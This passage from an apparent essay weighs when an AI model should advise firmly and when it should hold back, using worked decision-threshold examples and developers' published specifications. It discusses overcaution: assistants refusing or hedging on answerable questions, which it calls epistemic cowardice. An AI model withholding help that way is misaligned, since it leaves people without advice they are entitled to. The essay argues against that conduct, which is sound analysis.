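| Rain tomorrow | Be firm | 5% chance of rain | Rely on a current forecast, not memory | Paint the fence |
| Bladder infection | Unclear, because medicine is mixed | Depends on symptoms, allergies and pregnancy | Little evidence from real patients | Don't take them, and ask a doctor or pharmacist |
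| Ceasefire | Hold back | 90% chance | 41% after adjustment | Prepare, but don't enter yet |
| Sanctions | Hold back | Estimate the chance with and without them | No record of predicting effects | Depends on what the minister values |

An assistant can't give firm advice about when to paint a fence just because the weather is predictable. If waiting a day costs the owner $10 and ruined paint costs $100, he should paint only if the chance of rain is below 10%. An assistant that knows only that it rains on 30% of days at that time of year would tell him to wait. If it looks up the forecast and finds a 5% chance, it should tell him to paint.

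The assistant can be firm about the next step for the infection without being sure of the diagnosis. The old antibiotics may be the wrong drug or too few to complete a course, and a doctor or pharmacist can usually suggest something better. If she also has a fever and pain in her side, the infection may have reached her kidneys, so the assistant should tell her to get medical help the same day.

The aid agency can get firm advice even though the forecast is poor. The adjusted probability of a ceasefire is 41% if the assistant's first estimate deserves little trust and 83% if it deserves a lot. Suppose preparing the agency's trucks costs 10 and being unprepared when a ceasefire begins costs 100. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a ceasefire is above 10%, so the agency should prepare in either case. If it should commit drivers to a crossing date only when a ceasefire is at least 95%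 likely, it should wait in either case. The amount of trust the estimate deserves matters only for decisions with a threshold between 41% and 83%, such as whether to rent a warehouse near the border. For those decisions, the assistant should explain that the answer depends on how far the agency trusts the forecast.

The aide's question is harder because it is about an effect, so past results can't supply a weight. The assistant can still work out how large the effect would have to be. Let C be the cost of sanctions, V the value of the change in conduct, and d the amount by which sanctions raise its probability. If that change is the only benefit, sanctions are worthwhile when d × V is greater than C, which gives:

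Impose sanctions when d > C/V

For a minister who values the change at 20 times the cost of sanctions, sanctions are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of the change by more than 5 percentage points. For one who values it at 4 times the cost, they must raise it by more than 25 points. Suppose the assistant's best estimate is 10 points, but the effect could reasonably be anywhere from −5 to 20 because sanctions might also harden the government's position. The assistant can then only lean towards sanctions for the first minister, because much of the range lies below 5, but it can firmly advise the second minister against them, because the whole range lies below 25.

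So even the least predictable of the four requests can justify firm advice for a user with certain priorities. An assistant that always held back on foreign policy would not give that advice.

### The case for and against holding back

People usually have to make a decision even if an assistant won't advise them. If it declines to advise a minister's aide on sanctions, the minister will still decide whether to impose them, perhaps on the advice of someone who has thought about it less. Overconfident advisers also tend to be popular where errors are slow to show, so people may turn to a less careful source instead.

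An assistant can also be silent or vague to avoid criticism. Askell and Carlsmith call noncommittal answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice", and they count this as a breach of honesty. They also write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" for Anthropic. By these standards, an assistant may explain that nobody has a reliable estimate of the effect of sanctions, but it fails if it can estimate the effect and offers only "there are arguments on both sides".

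An assistant can repeat one mistake to a very large number of people. Suppose 1,000 people ask 1,000 independent advisers the same yes-or-no question, and each adviser has a 60% chance of being right. About 600 people will get the right answer, and almost never fewer than 550. If they all ask one assistant with the same accuracy, there is a 40% chance that all of them get the wrong answer. Human advisers also share mistakes, so the real difference is smaller. But in 2025 OpenAI already described its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of users.

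The risk that many users will be wrong together is a better argument for stating honest probabilities than for silence. If the assistant tells everyone to act, they may all make the same mistake, whereas if it tells them there is a 60% chance of success, those with little to lose may act while others wait, so a single error does less damage.

Shared errors matter more in politics and finance than in weather because people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. If a million depositors hear that their bank is likely to fail, for example, they can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Brenner makes a related point about intelligence. He expects AI systems within a government to compete with each other, and thinks surprise would become more likely if they ever reached a consensus. An assistant therefore has a reason to be careful with firm advice on these subjects even when its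 forecast is accurate.

Another reason to hold back is that an assistant can present a dispute about values as a matter of fact. The claim "Sanctions are the right response" combines a forecast of what sanctions will achieve with a judgement about how much hardship is acceptable. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests that an assistant asked how to vote shouldn't name a candidate, but could forecast what the country might look like under each one and discuss which future the person would prefer.

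That compromise is useful but not entirely neutral. An assistant that forecasts growth and unemployment but not pollution or prison numbers has already chosen which outcomes the voter will consider, so it should ask which ones they care about. AI also has little record of forecasting the effects of electing someone, and the essay's author accepts that AI forecasters are less well tested on long-run and society-wide questions. Two AI systems gave a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The author, whose movement was working for such a treaty, put less trust in these forecasts because the question was so unusual. That may be a sound reason, but people can easily find a reason to distrust any forecast they dislike.

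### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, so the new version builds its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

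The Spec also limits how far a model should go in deciding for people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but the decision remains the user's. An assistant can still make a firm recommendation. It can tell the first minister that sanctions look slightly better, given what that minister values, and leave the choice to the minister.

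Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists how much authority OpenAI gave each instruction in a previous version. "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, which context could override without the user asking. "Do not lie" was a stronger default, which a user could override only explicitly. So if a user's tone suggested they wanted a brisk answer, the model might drop its hedges, but it still shouldn't claim more confidence than it had.

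The earlier version also told models to provide information without giving regulated advice, which covers fields such as medicine and law. That rule separates subjects by whether they are regulated, not by how predictable they are. OpenAI (2024) had written in the first Model Spec that rules "aren't the right tool" for many conflicts, and gave controversial topics as an example.

Anthropic's current constitution replaced a 2023 list of principles in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even if official bodies disagree. They want frank answers to medical, legal and financial questions, and they count excessive caveats and "wishy-washy" responses as faults.

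They ask for more restraint in politics, where Claude should by default offer balanced information and keep its opinions on contested topics such as abortion to itself, as most professionals do with the public. This is also a rule about subjects, but it depends on how much people disagree rather than on how well anyone can predict. Some contested questions, such as those about abortion law, may require little forecasting, and a 30-day ceasefire forecast may involve little dispute about values. Claude could therefore decline to say whether sanctions are just and still estimate what they would achieve.

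Neither OpenAI's five values nor the constitution's guidance on calibration and politics makes firmness depend on how predictable a domain is. The constitution comes closest where it discusses dependence on AI. Askell and Carlsmith accept that people may rely on an assistant as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust responds to how reliable the assistant is. Users can hardly adjust their trust if an assistant sounds as sure about what sanctions will do as about whether it will rain.

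These documents describe what developers want, which may differ from what their assistants do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Anthropic has also published a test of whether models treat opposing political positions even-handedly, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored higher than GPT-5. But this test doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes, so a model could do well on it while being equally overconfident about what each side's policies would achieve.
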